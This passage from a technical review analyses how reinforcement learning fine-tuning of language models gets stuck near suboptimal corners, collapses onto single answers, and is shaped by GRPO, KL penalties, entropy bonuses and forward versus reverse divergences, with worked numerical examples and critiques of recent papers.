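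The best option keeps losing probability once the policy is near the wrong corner, because the second-best option's logit rises faster. Suppose the policy gives the best, second-best and worst options probabilities of 1%, 97% and 2%. Its average reward is 0.885, slightly below the second-best option's 0.9, because it still sometimes draws the worst option. The second-best option therefore has a positive advantage of 0.015. The best option's advantage is 0.115, nearly eight times larger, but its probability is 97 times smaller, so the second-best option's logit rises almost 13 times as fast. Mei and Osband call this self-trapping. They describe options better than the corner as allies, because these raise the average and reduce the corner's advantage. Worse options are harmful because they lower the average and increase that advantage.

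The trap loosens as the worst option disappears. Write x for the small probability of the best option and y for that of the worst. Near the corner, the best option's logit rises at about 0.1x and the second-best's at about 0.8y − 0.1x, so the best option starts to catch up only when x exceeds 4y. In general the threshold is

π(best)/π(worst) ≥ (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂)),

where the subscripts rank the rewards. A smaller gap between the two best rewards raises the threshold and prolongs the wait.

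Even with the worst option gone, the best option's probability x grows at only about 0.2x² per unit of time, so a policy that starts at x = 0.4% needs about 1,250 units of time, or roughly 3,100 steps of size 0.4, before the best option becomes likely.

Mei and Osband measured how the escape time depends on the reward gap Δ between the best two options. They simulated the flow with rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, started it with about 94% of the probability on the second option, and reduced Δ from 0.5 to 0.01. The escape time grew faster than 1/Δ. A rough calculation from the flow near the corner suggests growth like 1/Δ², so halving the gap would make the escape take about four times as long. A language model should therefore unlearn a mediocre habit more easily than a nearly perfect one, provided that the better alternative starts out equally rare in both cases.

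### What exact gradients guarantee

Mei and colleagues proved that the policy eventually moves away from worse options. Their theorem covers a finite set of options with rewards between 0 and 1, a separate logit for each option, exact gradients and a suitably small step size. If the starting policy gives every option some probability, the shortfall from the best reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. If several options tie for best, the proof tracks their combined probability.

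The speed depends on c, the lowest probability that the best option has during training. The shortfall after t steps is at most 5/(c²t). In the example c is about 0.004, so this bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after about three million steps, although the policy actually escapes after several thousand. The theorem therefore establishes where training ends up but gives little information about how long it takes. From a uniform start, c is at least 1/K, which gives a bound of 5K²/t. This bound is useful for ten options, but K is far too large for it to be useful when the options are all possible essays.

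With exact gradients, a wrong corner is not an attractor in the sense of a state to which the process returns, although Mei and Osband at one point call wrong corners attractors of ordinary policy gradient. Some nearby policies move towards such a corner at first, but all of them eventually leave. Staying near the corner is more like a repetition loop that no cutoff has made permanent. Both eventually end, but they may outlast any realistic budget.

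Warnings that the escape can take exponentially long also need qualifying. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a single choice from a chain of choices in which each leads to a new state. For a single choice, the known lower bound on the slowness grows like 1/c. In a chain, c can shrink exponentially with the number of states. A written answer is a long chain of token choices, so the exponential case may be relevant to language models. However, the result concerns worst cases, which natural text need not resemble.

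### Sampled updates and the committal rate

Real training updates on options sampled from the policy rather than on the exact gradient, so it can get stuck in another way. If an unlucky run of samples makes a bad option much more probable, the next samples are likely to be the same option, and the algorithm may never sample a better one.

Mei and colleagues measure this danger by asking how fast the probability of an option a would approach 1 if the policy drew a at every step forever. The committal rate is the largest α for which t^α (1 − π(a)) stays bounded as t grows. A rate of 1 means the chance of drawing anything else falls roughly like 1/t. An infinite rate means it falls faster than any power of 1/t, for example exponentially.

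They proved that an algorithm can be certain to reach the best option only if its committal rate on every worse option is at most 1. The reason comes from adding up small chances. If the chance of drawing something else at step t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of never having done so after T steps is 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero. The policy is sure to try another option eventually. Now suppose that two options start level and that each draw of the worse one raises its logit by 1 relative to the other. The chance that the policy draws the worse option every time is

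0.5 × 0.73 × 0.88 × 0.95 × … ≈ 0.30.

The factors approach 1 so quickly that their product does not shrink to zero. As a result, the policy draws the worse option at every step in about 30% of runs.

Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1, and its sampled version converges to the best option, in the sense that the probability of a shortfall goes to zero. Natural policy gradient rescales the update to remove the factor π(a), so with exact gradients it escapes corners much faster. With sampled gradients, however, its committal rate is infinite, and it can converge to any option, including the worst, with positive probability. Mei and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. An algorithm can't both be certain to find the best option and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t, unless outside information lets it react differently to good and bad options.

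They use the result to explain why widely used algorithms perform so differently across random seeds, since they regard two of these, TRPO and PPO, as descendants of natural policy gradient. The result applies less directly to language models. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, note that developers rarely use natural policy gradient after pretraining because it takes too much computation, although PPO limits its updates in a related way. The theorem also assumes positive rewards without noise. A low committal rate is necessary but not sufficient, because an algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

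### Groups with identical scores

GRPO comes close to that last case when the policy is at a corner. If all the answers in a group get the same score, every score equals the group's mean, so there is no update, whether the answers are all right or all wrong.

Drawing the same answer for ever would therefore leave a GRPO policy where it is, with a committal rate of zero. Identical groups do not drive it deeper into a wrong corner, as they can with sampled natural policy gradient. But they don't help it out either, and near a corner almost all groups are identical. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones, if each is right with probability p:

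1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With eight answers per group, 99% of groups contain both right and wrong answers when the policy's chance of answering correctly is p = 0.5. This share falls to 7.7% at p = 0.01 and 0.8% at p = 0.001. It is the same for p and 1 − p, so a policy that is right 99% of the time also learns from only 7.7% of its groups.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) extends this to a forecast for a whole run by adding up each group's chance of containing at least one answer that uses the required action and succeeds. With groups of eight and an initial success rate of one in a thousand, 1,000 groups should include about eight with such an answer. At one in a million, the expected number falls to 0.008, and the model will probably learn nothing about that action. In experiments with small models, actions that reinforcement learning had seemed unable to discover did appear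 once training provided enough chances for them to be sampled and succeed.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does speed up the escape from a corner where nearly everything is wrong, provided that the groups are large. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the average behaviour of GRPO with a perfect checker and find that the probability p of a wrong answer obeys

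dp/dt = −η [p(1 − p)]^(3/2),

where η is the learning rate. Without the division, the exponent would be 2. If right answers start with a probability q of one in 10,000, the time to escape is about 2/√q = 200 units with the division and 1/q = 10,000 without it, taking η as 1. The catch is that the equation describes an average over many samples. With eight answers per group, the policy would wait for about 1,250 groups on average before it saw a single right answer.

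### Equally good answers

In the cases so far, one option has been the best, and a perfect optimiser should concentrate on it. Mode collapse is more puzzling when several answers earn the same reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy that puts all its probability on correct answers maximises the usual objective for checkable tasks, however it divides that probability between the answers. Training may still favour one answer over the others on the way to such a policy.

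Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, state the effect as a theorem. Under the softmax gradient flow, any two options i and j satisfy

d/dt ln(π(i)/π(j)) = π(i)A(i) − π(j)A(j).

This follows from subtracting one logit's rate of change from the other's. If both options have the same positive advantage, the more probable one becomes even more probable relative to the other. The paper concludes that the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, regularization or optimization algorithm.

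The equation is right, but the conclusion goes too far. Suppose two right answers start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one with 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.2. Their logits rise at rates of 0.10 and 0.06, so the logarithm of their probability ratio grows at a rate of 0.04. The more likely right answer therefore becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both earn the full reward.

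However, the advantage of a right answer in this example always equals the probability of the wrong answer. The drift is therefore π(wrong) × [π(first) − π(second)], which shrinks as the policy improves. Solving the flow gives the following path.

| Time (approx.) | Wrong | First right answer | Second right answer | Ratio of right answers | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 0.04 |
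| 60 | 1% | 78% | 21% | 3.8 | 0.006 |
| 570 | 0.1% | 90% | 9.5% | 9.5 | 0.0008 |
| 5,300 | 0.01% | 96.5% | 3.5% | 28 | 0.00009 |

The ratio is 9.5 at time 570, but it would have passed ten billion by then if the drift had stayed at 0.04. Exponential growth requires a positive drift that doesn't fade, but Sinha and colleagues infer it from positive drift alone. Here the wrong answer's probability falls like 1/t, and the ratio eventually grows like the square root of time. Because the ratio has no upper limit, the exact flow still leads to complete collapse, but ever more slowly. Their claim of exponential growth also fails when one option is uniquely best. Mei and colleagues proved that the shortfall then can't shrink faster than 1/t, as it would if the best option's lead grew exponentially.

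If the groups are large, GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change the policy's path. It multiplies every logit's rate of change by the same factor, so the policy passes through the same states at different times. With or without the division, the two right answers have probabilities of 78% and 21% when the wrong answer's probability reaches 1%.

The optimization algorithm does make a difference. With exact natural policy gradient, the log-ratio of the probabilities of answers i and j changes at a rate of r(i) − r(j), so two answers with equal reward keep their original proportions. Sinha and colleagues state in their abstract that the log-ratio changes linearly with the difference in reward, which describes natural policy gradient but does not match their own theorem.

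Regularization also changes the result. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties, as long as the objective remains expected return. But adding either term changes the objective, so this condition excludes the cases the claim is meant to cover. With an entropy bonus of strength 0.5, the log-ratio in the example initially falls at a rate of 0.07 instead of rising at 0.04. More generally, Mei and colleagues show that with an entropy bonus, options with equal rewards have equal probabilities at the optimum.

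It also matters what counts as an option. In one test, Sinha and colleagues trained a policy to move through a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one of which it could reach by 35 paths and the other by seven. With GRPO and an entropy bonus, nearly all the samples ended up at the first. An entropy bonus over whole paths would favour the first end point by five to one even at its optimum, because it equalises the paths and not the places where they end. A bonus on token choices could similarly favour an answer that has many possible phrasings. (The paper's own remedy divides each outcome's reward by its frequency.)

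### How sampling tips the balance

Two equally good answers that start with equal probabilities would remain equally likely under the exact flow, but random sampling drives them apart. Lochab and colleagues trained a small softmax policy with several options, three of them correct, from a uniform start. GRPO amplified whichever correct option happened to appear more often in the early samples, until the policy collapsed onto it. When the correct options started with different probabilities, the policy concentrated on the one that started with the highest probability.

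A finite group can also miss a rare right answer. *F-GRPO* (2026) examines groups that contain both common right answers and wrong ones, but no rare right answer. Such a group produces an update that favours the common answers, so the rare answer can lose probability even as the policy becomes more accurate. Suppose common right answers have a probability of 49%, a rare right answer 1% and wrong answers 50%. The chance of drawing such a group is 49% with two samples, 92% with eight, 53% with 64 and 8% with 256. In very small groups, all the samples often receive the same reward, which produces no update, while very large groups usually include the rare answer. Practical group sizes may lie in the range where the problem is worst.

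Lochab and colleagues call this loss irreversible once an answer's probability is far below one divided by the group size. That is a reasonable practical warning, but softmax never reduces a probability to zero, and the answer's probability can still rise if it happens to be sampled in a group that also contains wrong answers. They also argue that the drift gets stronger as the gap between two answers widens. This holds only if the advantage of a right answer stays about the same, and in the example above the advantage shrank faster than the gap grew.

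A policy that puts all its probability on a single best answer is therefore an attractor. When several answers are equally good, the reward does not restore any particular division of probability among them once the wrong answers are gone. Collapse in this case is a drift that occurs as the policy approaches full accuracy, and it stops at a point that depends on the starting policy and on chance.

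### When entropy falls

The same flow predicts whether an update lowers or raises entropy. Cui and colleagues give the general rule, which they adapted from earlier work by Jiacai Liu. Start from H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) and change the logits by small amounts Δz(a). Each probability then changes by

Δπ(a) ≈ π(a) [Δz(a) − Σ π(b) Δz(b)],

because an option gains only if its logit rises by more than the average. The change in entropy is

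ΔH ≈ −Σ Δπ(a) [ln π(a) + 1].

The 1 drops out because the changes in probability add up to zero. Substituting the expression for Δπ(a) leaves

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π(a), Δz(a)),

where the covariance weights each option by its probability. Entropy falls when the logits of already probable options tend to rise by more than those of improbable ones. For ordinary policy gradient Δz(a) is ηπ(a)A(a), and for natural policy gradient it is ηA(a).

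Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three actions, which gives it an entropy of 0.802 nats. Its logits change in proportion to the advantages, with a step size of 0.1.

| Rewards | Advantages | Covariance with advantages | Predicted change in entropy | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.9 | 0.150 | −0.0150 | −0.0148 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 | −0.150 | +0.0150 | +0.0151 |

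Rewarding the two common options lowers entropy, and rewarding only the rare one raises it. Ordinary policy gradient gives the same signs, but the magnitude of the covariance is only 0.032 because the extra factor π(a) shrinks the update to the rare option.

The increase in entropy in the second case is temporary. As the third option becomes more probable, rewarding it starts to reinforce an already common option, and entropy falls towards zero. Reward training should therefore lower entropy from the beginning if the model is usually right, but may raise it for a time if training uncovers a rare success. Cui and colleagues also checked the rule in real training runs.

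Entropy alone doesn't show whether a policy has found the right answer. In the example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, entropy starts at 0.25 nats and rises to about 0.8 as the policy leaves the worst option. It then falls to about 0.03 as the policy puts nearly all its probability on the second-best option. Training would look finished to an engineer who saw only this low point, but entropy must rise again for the policy to escape.

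### What the bandit picture omits

The theory assumes a perfect scorer, but real checkers make mistakes. Rad and colleagues include these mistakes in their analysis of GRPO through a single number, J, which is the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. As long as J is positive, the mistakes slow learning down but don't change where it ends. If J is negative, wrong answers take over, and a corner where they hold all the probability becomes an attractor. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. This suggests that the bandit analysis can describe at least the overall accuracy of a real language model reasonably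 well.

A bandit problem also involves only one choice, while a model chooses hundreds or thousands of tokens and usually gets a single score at the end. If a wrong answer contains many sound steps, the update makes those steps less likely as well as the mistake. Practical algorithms differ from the bandit setting in other ways, such as limiting the size of an update and making several updates on the same batch.

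The theory's most important omission is that a language model has no separate logit for each answer. The same weights produce every answer to every prompt, so an update on one question changes the policy on others. This can help a stuck policy, because practice on an easier question may raise the probability of an answer that the policy would never have sampled on a harder one. It can also spread a collapse, as in the models that lost variety even on questions they had not yet solved.

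Mei and Osband show that guarantees for bandits can fail under this sharing. Their method, Delightful Policy Gradient, multiplies each term of the update by a weight that is small for actions that are both rare and worse than average. In a bandit, this removes the self-trapping effect of harmful options. They then let a single parameter set the probability p of the same action in two situations, where the action earns 10 in one and loses 100 in the other. The best policy never takes the action, and ordinary policy gradient correctly drives p to zero. The limiting version of their method avoids self-trapping by ignoring every negative advantage, but this also discards the updates from losing 100, so p settles at 1/11 and the policy loses about four points on average.

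The same method nevertheless worked well in a neural network. Mei and Osband trained a small network to give one fixed wrong answer to every picture of a handwritten digit, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then rewarded correct answers for 10,000 steps. With ordinary policy gradient, the final error was higher the longer the network had been trained on the wrong answer. With their method, the final error hardly depended on how long that initial training lasted. Corners can therefore slow learning in a network with shared weights too, although the bandit proofs do not cover this case.

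*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* reports another effect that separate logits could not produce. Across 210 runs, small models had to learn to switch on a useful action under nine different rules. When the action was rare at the start, each run learned it under all nine rules or under none. If each rule had been a separate bandit, many runs would have learned the action under only some of the rules by chance.

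## Theory of what a reference model and an entropy bonus change

Reward alone does not favor any particular mix of equally good answers, so chance and the training rule decide which mix the policy ends up with. Adding a KL penalty or an entropy bonus makes a single policy optimal and pulls training towards it. Some of the disagreement about regularization comes from confusing how varied that policy is with how strongly training pulls towards it.

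### The target under a KL penalty

Write β for the strength of the KL penalty and consider a single prompt. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the sums run over all possible answers y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier μ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

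r(y) − β [ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + μ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A large β leaves the reference almost unchanged, while a small β strongly favours the highest rewards.

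Putting π\* back into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β D_KL(π‖π\*).

A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The policy π\* is therefore the only optimum, and raising the objective means moving the trained policy closer to it.

The penalty also changes which states are attractors. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, study a model that learns to find paths through a graph. They prove that at a fixed point of KL-regularized training, each option has either zero probability or a probability given by a formula of the same form as π\*. An exact corner is therefore still a fixed point, but it is no longer an attractor, even if it is on the best answer. An answer's reward after the penalty is r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which rises without limit as π(y) approaches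 zero, so any small move away from the corner will grow.

However, the pull can be very weak. Suppose two right answers are equally likely under the reference, but the policy has drifted to 99% and 1%. With β = 0.01, the rarer answer's penalised reward is higher by only β ln 99 ≈ 0.046, compared with a reward of 1 for being right. Under the exact softmax flow, the rarer answer would need about 600 units of time, or 1,500 steps of size 0.4, to rise from 1% to 2%. In a real run, sampling noise could easily outweigh a pull this weak. Sinha and colleagues write that the KL term only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. This is a fair description of a training run of limited length, but it is too pessimistic about the optimum in this example, which is an even split for any positive β.

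### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π\* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, a belief about what text is likely before any evidence. The factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior.

This becomes exact with a yes-or-no variable for whether a text is acceptable, for example inoffensive. If the reward r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that text y is acceptable, then exp(r(y)) is that probability. With β = 1, the optimum is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being acceptable. The regularized objective is then a lower bound on the log-probability that a text from the reference model is acceptable, and training tightens the bound. Statisticians call this variational inference.

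On this reading, a small β also turns the reward into overwhelming evidence, and a posterior keeps the variety of its prior only if the evidence is modest. Suppose one text is inoffensive with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.45. At β = 1, the evidence favours the first by two to one. At β = 0.1, it favours the first by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one, as if ten independent observers had each reported the same thing. At β = 0.01, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰.

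Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that the KL penalty explains how RLHF keeps the fluency and diversity of the original model, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the problem. They cite evidence that reward maximisation without a divergence term leads to degenerate text, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. This supports the claim that the target distribution matters, but it doesn't show that every target is diverse. They also acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

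The most useful distinction in this theory is between choosing a target and approximating it. A developer can choose a target that is too narrow, or choose a varied one and fail to approximate it, and the two mistakes need different remedies.

### An entropy bonus as a uniform reference

If the reference gives each of V options the same probability, 1/V, the divergence from it is

D_KL(π‖uniform) = ln V − H(π).

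Since ln V is a constant, an entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty with a uniform reference. Write λ for its strength. With a KL penalty and an entropy bonus together, the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+λ)) exp(r(y)/(β+λ)),

as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The bonus flattens the reference, and both terms reduce the influence of the reward.

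The earlier example, "The keeper opened the", shows the difference if "clock" earns 0.1 more reward than the other three tokens.

| Next token | Reference | KL penalty, β = 0.1 | Entropy bonus, λ = 0.1 | Both at 0.05 | KL penalty, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 64.4% | 61.0% | 17.5% | 38.7% | 0.09% |
| letter | 23.7% | 22.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 0.03% |
| window | 8.7% | 8.3% | 17.5% | 14.3% | 0.01% |
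| clock | 3.2% | 8.3% | 47.5% | 23.5% | 99.86% |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 0.01 |

With a large vocabulary, the entropy bonus can leave most of the probability on wrong tokens, even though it looks like the better way to keep variety when there are four sensible tokens. A real vocabulary may have 150,000 tokens, nearly all wrong at any given position, and the uniform reference gives them all equal probability. If a single token is right and its reward is 10λ higher than the others', it is about 22,000 times as likely as any one wrong token at the optimum, but the wrong tokens together still take 87% of the probability. The right token reaches 99% only when the gap is at least 16.5λ.

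The problem grows with length if the bonus adds up over tokens. There are about e^11,900 possible strings of 1,000 tokens, but only about e^1,000 are sensible if sensible text has an entropy of about 1 nat per token. Even if every sensible text got a reward of 1 and everything else got 0, the optimum would be mostly nonsense unless λ were below about 0.00009. Training starts from a language model and changes rare tokens' logits slowly, so a run may never get near that optimum. But the bonus always pushes towards it, whereas a KL penalty doesn't push towards nonsense because the reference already gives nonsense very little probability.

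The same slow movement of rare logits can also make the bonus too weak. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites work by Eysenbach and Levine for the point that an entropy bonus does not prevent collapse once a policy is confident in a suboptimal answer.

### When the target is itself narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a regularized objective can itself prescribe collapse. If that is right, more computing power and better optimization would only bring the policy closer to a narrow target. Their argument uses the ratio of two answers' probabilities at the optimum, in which Z cancels:

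ln(π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)) = ln(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one scores 0.1 higher. With β = 0.01, the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer become e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, they become about 10⁴³ to 1. Reward models give continuous scores, so two equally good essays will rarely score exactly the same, and a difference that no reader would notice can determine which one the model produces. An entropy bonus without a KL penalty is equally sensitive to small score differences.

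Now suppose, as is usual in RLVR, that both answers are correct and get the same reward, but the first is 9 times as likely as the second under the reference model. The reward term vanishes, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 for any β. Weakening the penalty doesn't make the rarer answer more likely relative to the other.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which answer wins. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The two answers are equally likely at

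β = (1 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.13.

Above that value of β, the target gives more probability to the familiar answer, and below it, to the better one. Both may be common only in a narrow range of β, and with many answers there may be no β at which all of them are common.

The word "collapse" fits the first case better than the second. An objective that keeps two right answers at 9 to 1 preserves the narrowness of the reference but does not add to it. It also protects the balance between right answers better than reward alone does. Under the unpenalised flow, two right answers that started at 50% and 30% kept moving apart. With a KL penalty of 0.1 and the same starting policy as the reference, the target is 62.5% and 37.5%, which is the original ratio.

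Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, describe the equal-reward case as a "reinforcement bias", because each right answer gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. If two right answers start at 45% and 5% and the wrong ones disappear, they end at 90% and 10%. The first gains 45 percentage points and the second only 5, but the ratio between them is still 9 to 1. Gai and colleagues measure diversity by the spread of probability within the right answers, so by their measure diversity is unchanged.

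Their second mechanism, selection bias, does reduce diversity. In their model, the training algorithm treats any answer it hasn't sampled as earning no reward, even if the answer is correct. With eight samples from the starting policy above, it would miss the 5% answer 66% of the time and the 45% answer less than 1% of the time. If it misses only the 5% answer, the target odds in favor of the 45% answer rise from 9:1 to about 200,000:1 at β = 0.1. Later samples could still correct the mistake in an ongoing run.

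GX-Chen and colleagues tested the prediction by training small policies over 100 tokens for 3,000 steps, each starting from a uniform distribution. As predicted, the trained policies never favoured the less familiar of two equally correct groups of tokens.

A test on a language model is harder to reconcile with the theory. Qwen2.5-3B was asked to pick 1 or 2 at random and received the same reward for either answer if the format was right. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the original model favoured.

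GX-Chen and colleagues present this as support for their account, but under the objective, the odds between the two numbers should stay the same as in the original model. If the runs started with a mixture and ended with one number, they became narrower than the target. Any run that settled on 2 moved in the wrong direction. The results fit the weak pull and the drift from sampling better than a narrow target. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, these runs look like failures of approximation.

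A developer who wants a more even target distribution can change the reward. At β = 0.01, adding β ln 9 ≈ 0.022 to the reward for the rarer answer would turn a 9-to-1 split into an even one. GX-Chen and colleagues build a training method on this correction.

### Possible is not the same as likely

Some proofs appear to show that regularization rules out mode collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to catch them. They show that if the reference has full support, meaning it gives every action some probability, then the regularized optimum does too. They conclude that the first model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

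The proof is correct, since a positive number multiplied by an exponential is still positive. But the last column of the table above also has full support, and "clock" has 99.86% of the probability there. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 2.6 for the reference and 1.01 for that column. At odds of 10⁴³ to 1, the other answer has nonzero probability but would almost never be sampled. Softmax policies have full support even without a penalty, so full support can't distinguish a varied policy from a collapsed one. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest rewards as the penalty weakens.

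Keeping options likely also has a drawback. In their path-finding study, Wang and colleagues describe how the KL penalty stops a valid step from disappearing when the base model assigns it low probability, but also stops that step from becoming common, which limits accuracy when the base model is poor.

### Forward and reverse divergence

The penalty used so far, D_KL(π‖π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence. It averages over the policy's own answers, so it adds little penalty when the policy leaves out an answer that the reference gives often. The forward divergence, D_KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's answers and becomes very large if the policy almost never gives one of them. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

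Several groups blame mode collapse on this difference. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises the reverse KL to a target and so concentrates on parts of it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have overlooked other divergences as a way to preserve pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

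GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the labels apply when the policy cannot match the target. If a single bell curve has to approximate a distribution with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL fits it to one peak, while minimizing forward KL spreads it over both. A flexible policy can match both peaks exactly, which makes both divergences zero. They consider language models flexible enough to do this.

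The dispute therefore depends on how closely a real policy can match its target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the target to be the reference model restricted to right answers, and attributes collapse to reverse KL when the policy can't represent that target. Dropping one of two equally common right answers raises a policy's divergence from the reference by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.01, the added penalty is equivalent to losing 0.007 in reward. If producing both answers makes the policy slightly less accurate, it could therefore do better by dropping one, as long as that raises accuracy by at least 0.7 percentage points. A policy that could produce both without mistakes would gain nothing by dropping either.

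Measuring the forward divergence from that target would put an infinite penalty on dropping an answer completely, but calculating it requires samples from the target, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* calls intractable.

It is easier to keep the usual reward and replace only the penalty with D_KL(π_ref‖π). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this objective splits into a reward term and a term that trains the policy to imitate the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum,

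π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers have equal rewards, the denominators match and 9 to 1 again stays at 9 to 1. Unequal rewards give very different results under the two penalties. The table shows the odds when two answers are equally likely under the reference and one scores 0.1 higher.

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
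|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* states that both penalties tend to prescribe concentrated targets under common settings. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a similar result for the forward penalty: if the best answer has a reward at least Δ higher than any other and probability q under the reference, the others together get at most β(1 − q)/Δ of the probability. The abstract's claim is true, but the forward penalty needs a much larger reward gap to concentrate the target as much. To put 99.9% of the probability on the better of two answers that are equally likely under the reference, the reverse penalty needs a reward gap of about 7β and the forward penalty needs one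 of about 500β.

Mode-seeking isn't always a fault, either. Lambert describes a policy with one mode for old knowledge and another for a new task. In that example, reverse KL moves the new mode to the target and leaves the old one unchanged, while forward KL takes probability from the old mode.

### What a repetition loop costs

A KL penalty may protect a model only weakly from repetition loops, even though most text from the reference model does not loop. The penalty depends on the probability the reference model assigns to each token in its context, and loops are self-reinforcing, so each repetition makes the next more probable.

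For a policy that always writes one fixed text y, the divergence simplifies to

D_KL(π‖π_ref) = −ln π_ref(y) = −Σ ln π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens).

The table applies this to a text of 1,000 tokens.

| Fixed text | Reference probability per token | KL cost (nats) | Charge at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong loop | 0.999 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Weaker loop | 0.99 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary text | 0.37 (1 nat per token) | 1,000 | 10 |

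If the reward can't exceed 1, the penalty at this β for collapsing onto one ordinary text outweighs any reward the policy could gain, but the penalty for collapsing onto a strong loop is almost zero.

Starting a loop also incurs a KL penalty, because the early copies are less probable than the later ones. In the simple map from the discussion of self-reinforcement, with k = 3 and a ceiling of 0.999, suppose a ten-token sentence repeats and each of its tokens starts at probability 0.40. The first three copies add about 15 nats to the penalty. The full 1,000 tokens add about 17, which lowers the reward by 0.17 at β = 0.01, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the first three copies.

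The KL divergence from the reference model needed for looping can be even smaller if the policy may use any loop. Restricting the reference to a set of outputs gives a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. If 1% of the reference's outputs fall into some loop, a policy that always loops, with the same mix of loops as the reference, has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats.

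Even when the penalty for looping is small, training won't make loops more common unless they earn more reward than other outputs, because a policy that stays at the reference incurs no penalty. Whether loops spread therefore depends much more on how they are scored than on the penalty. In the example where 1% of outputs loop, suppose that looping outputs score 0.05 higher than the rest, perhaps because a reward model favours length. At β = 0.01, 60% of outputs then loop at the optimum. If looping outputs score 0.05 lower, perhaps because they hit the length limit before giving an answer, the share falls to 0.007%.

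An entropy bonus opposes a loop more directly than a KL penalty does. A policy that always writes the same loop has zero entropy, while varied text at 1 nat per token has 1,000 nats over 1,000 tokens. With a bonus of λ = 0.001 per nat, the looping policy would receive one unit less reward than the varied one, whereas a KL penalty of the same strength would subtract 0.017. Choosing at random among a million different loops would add only 14 nats of entropy.

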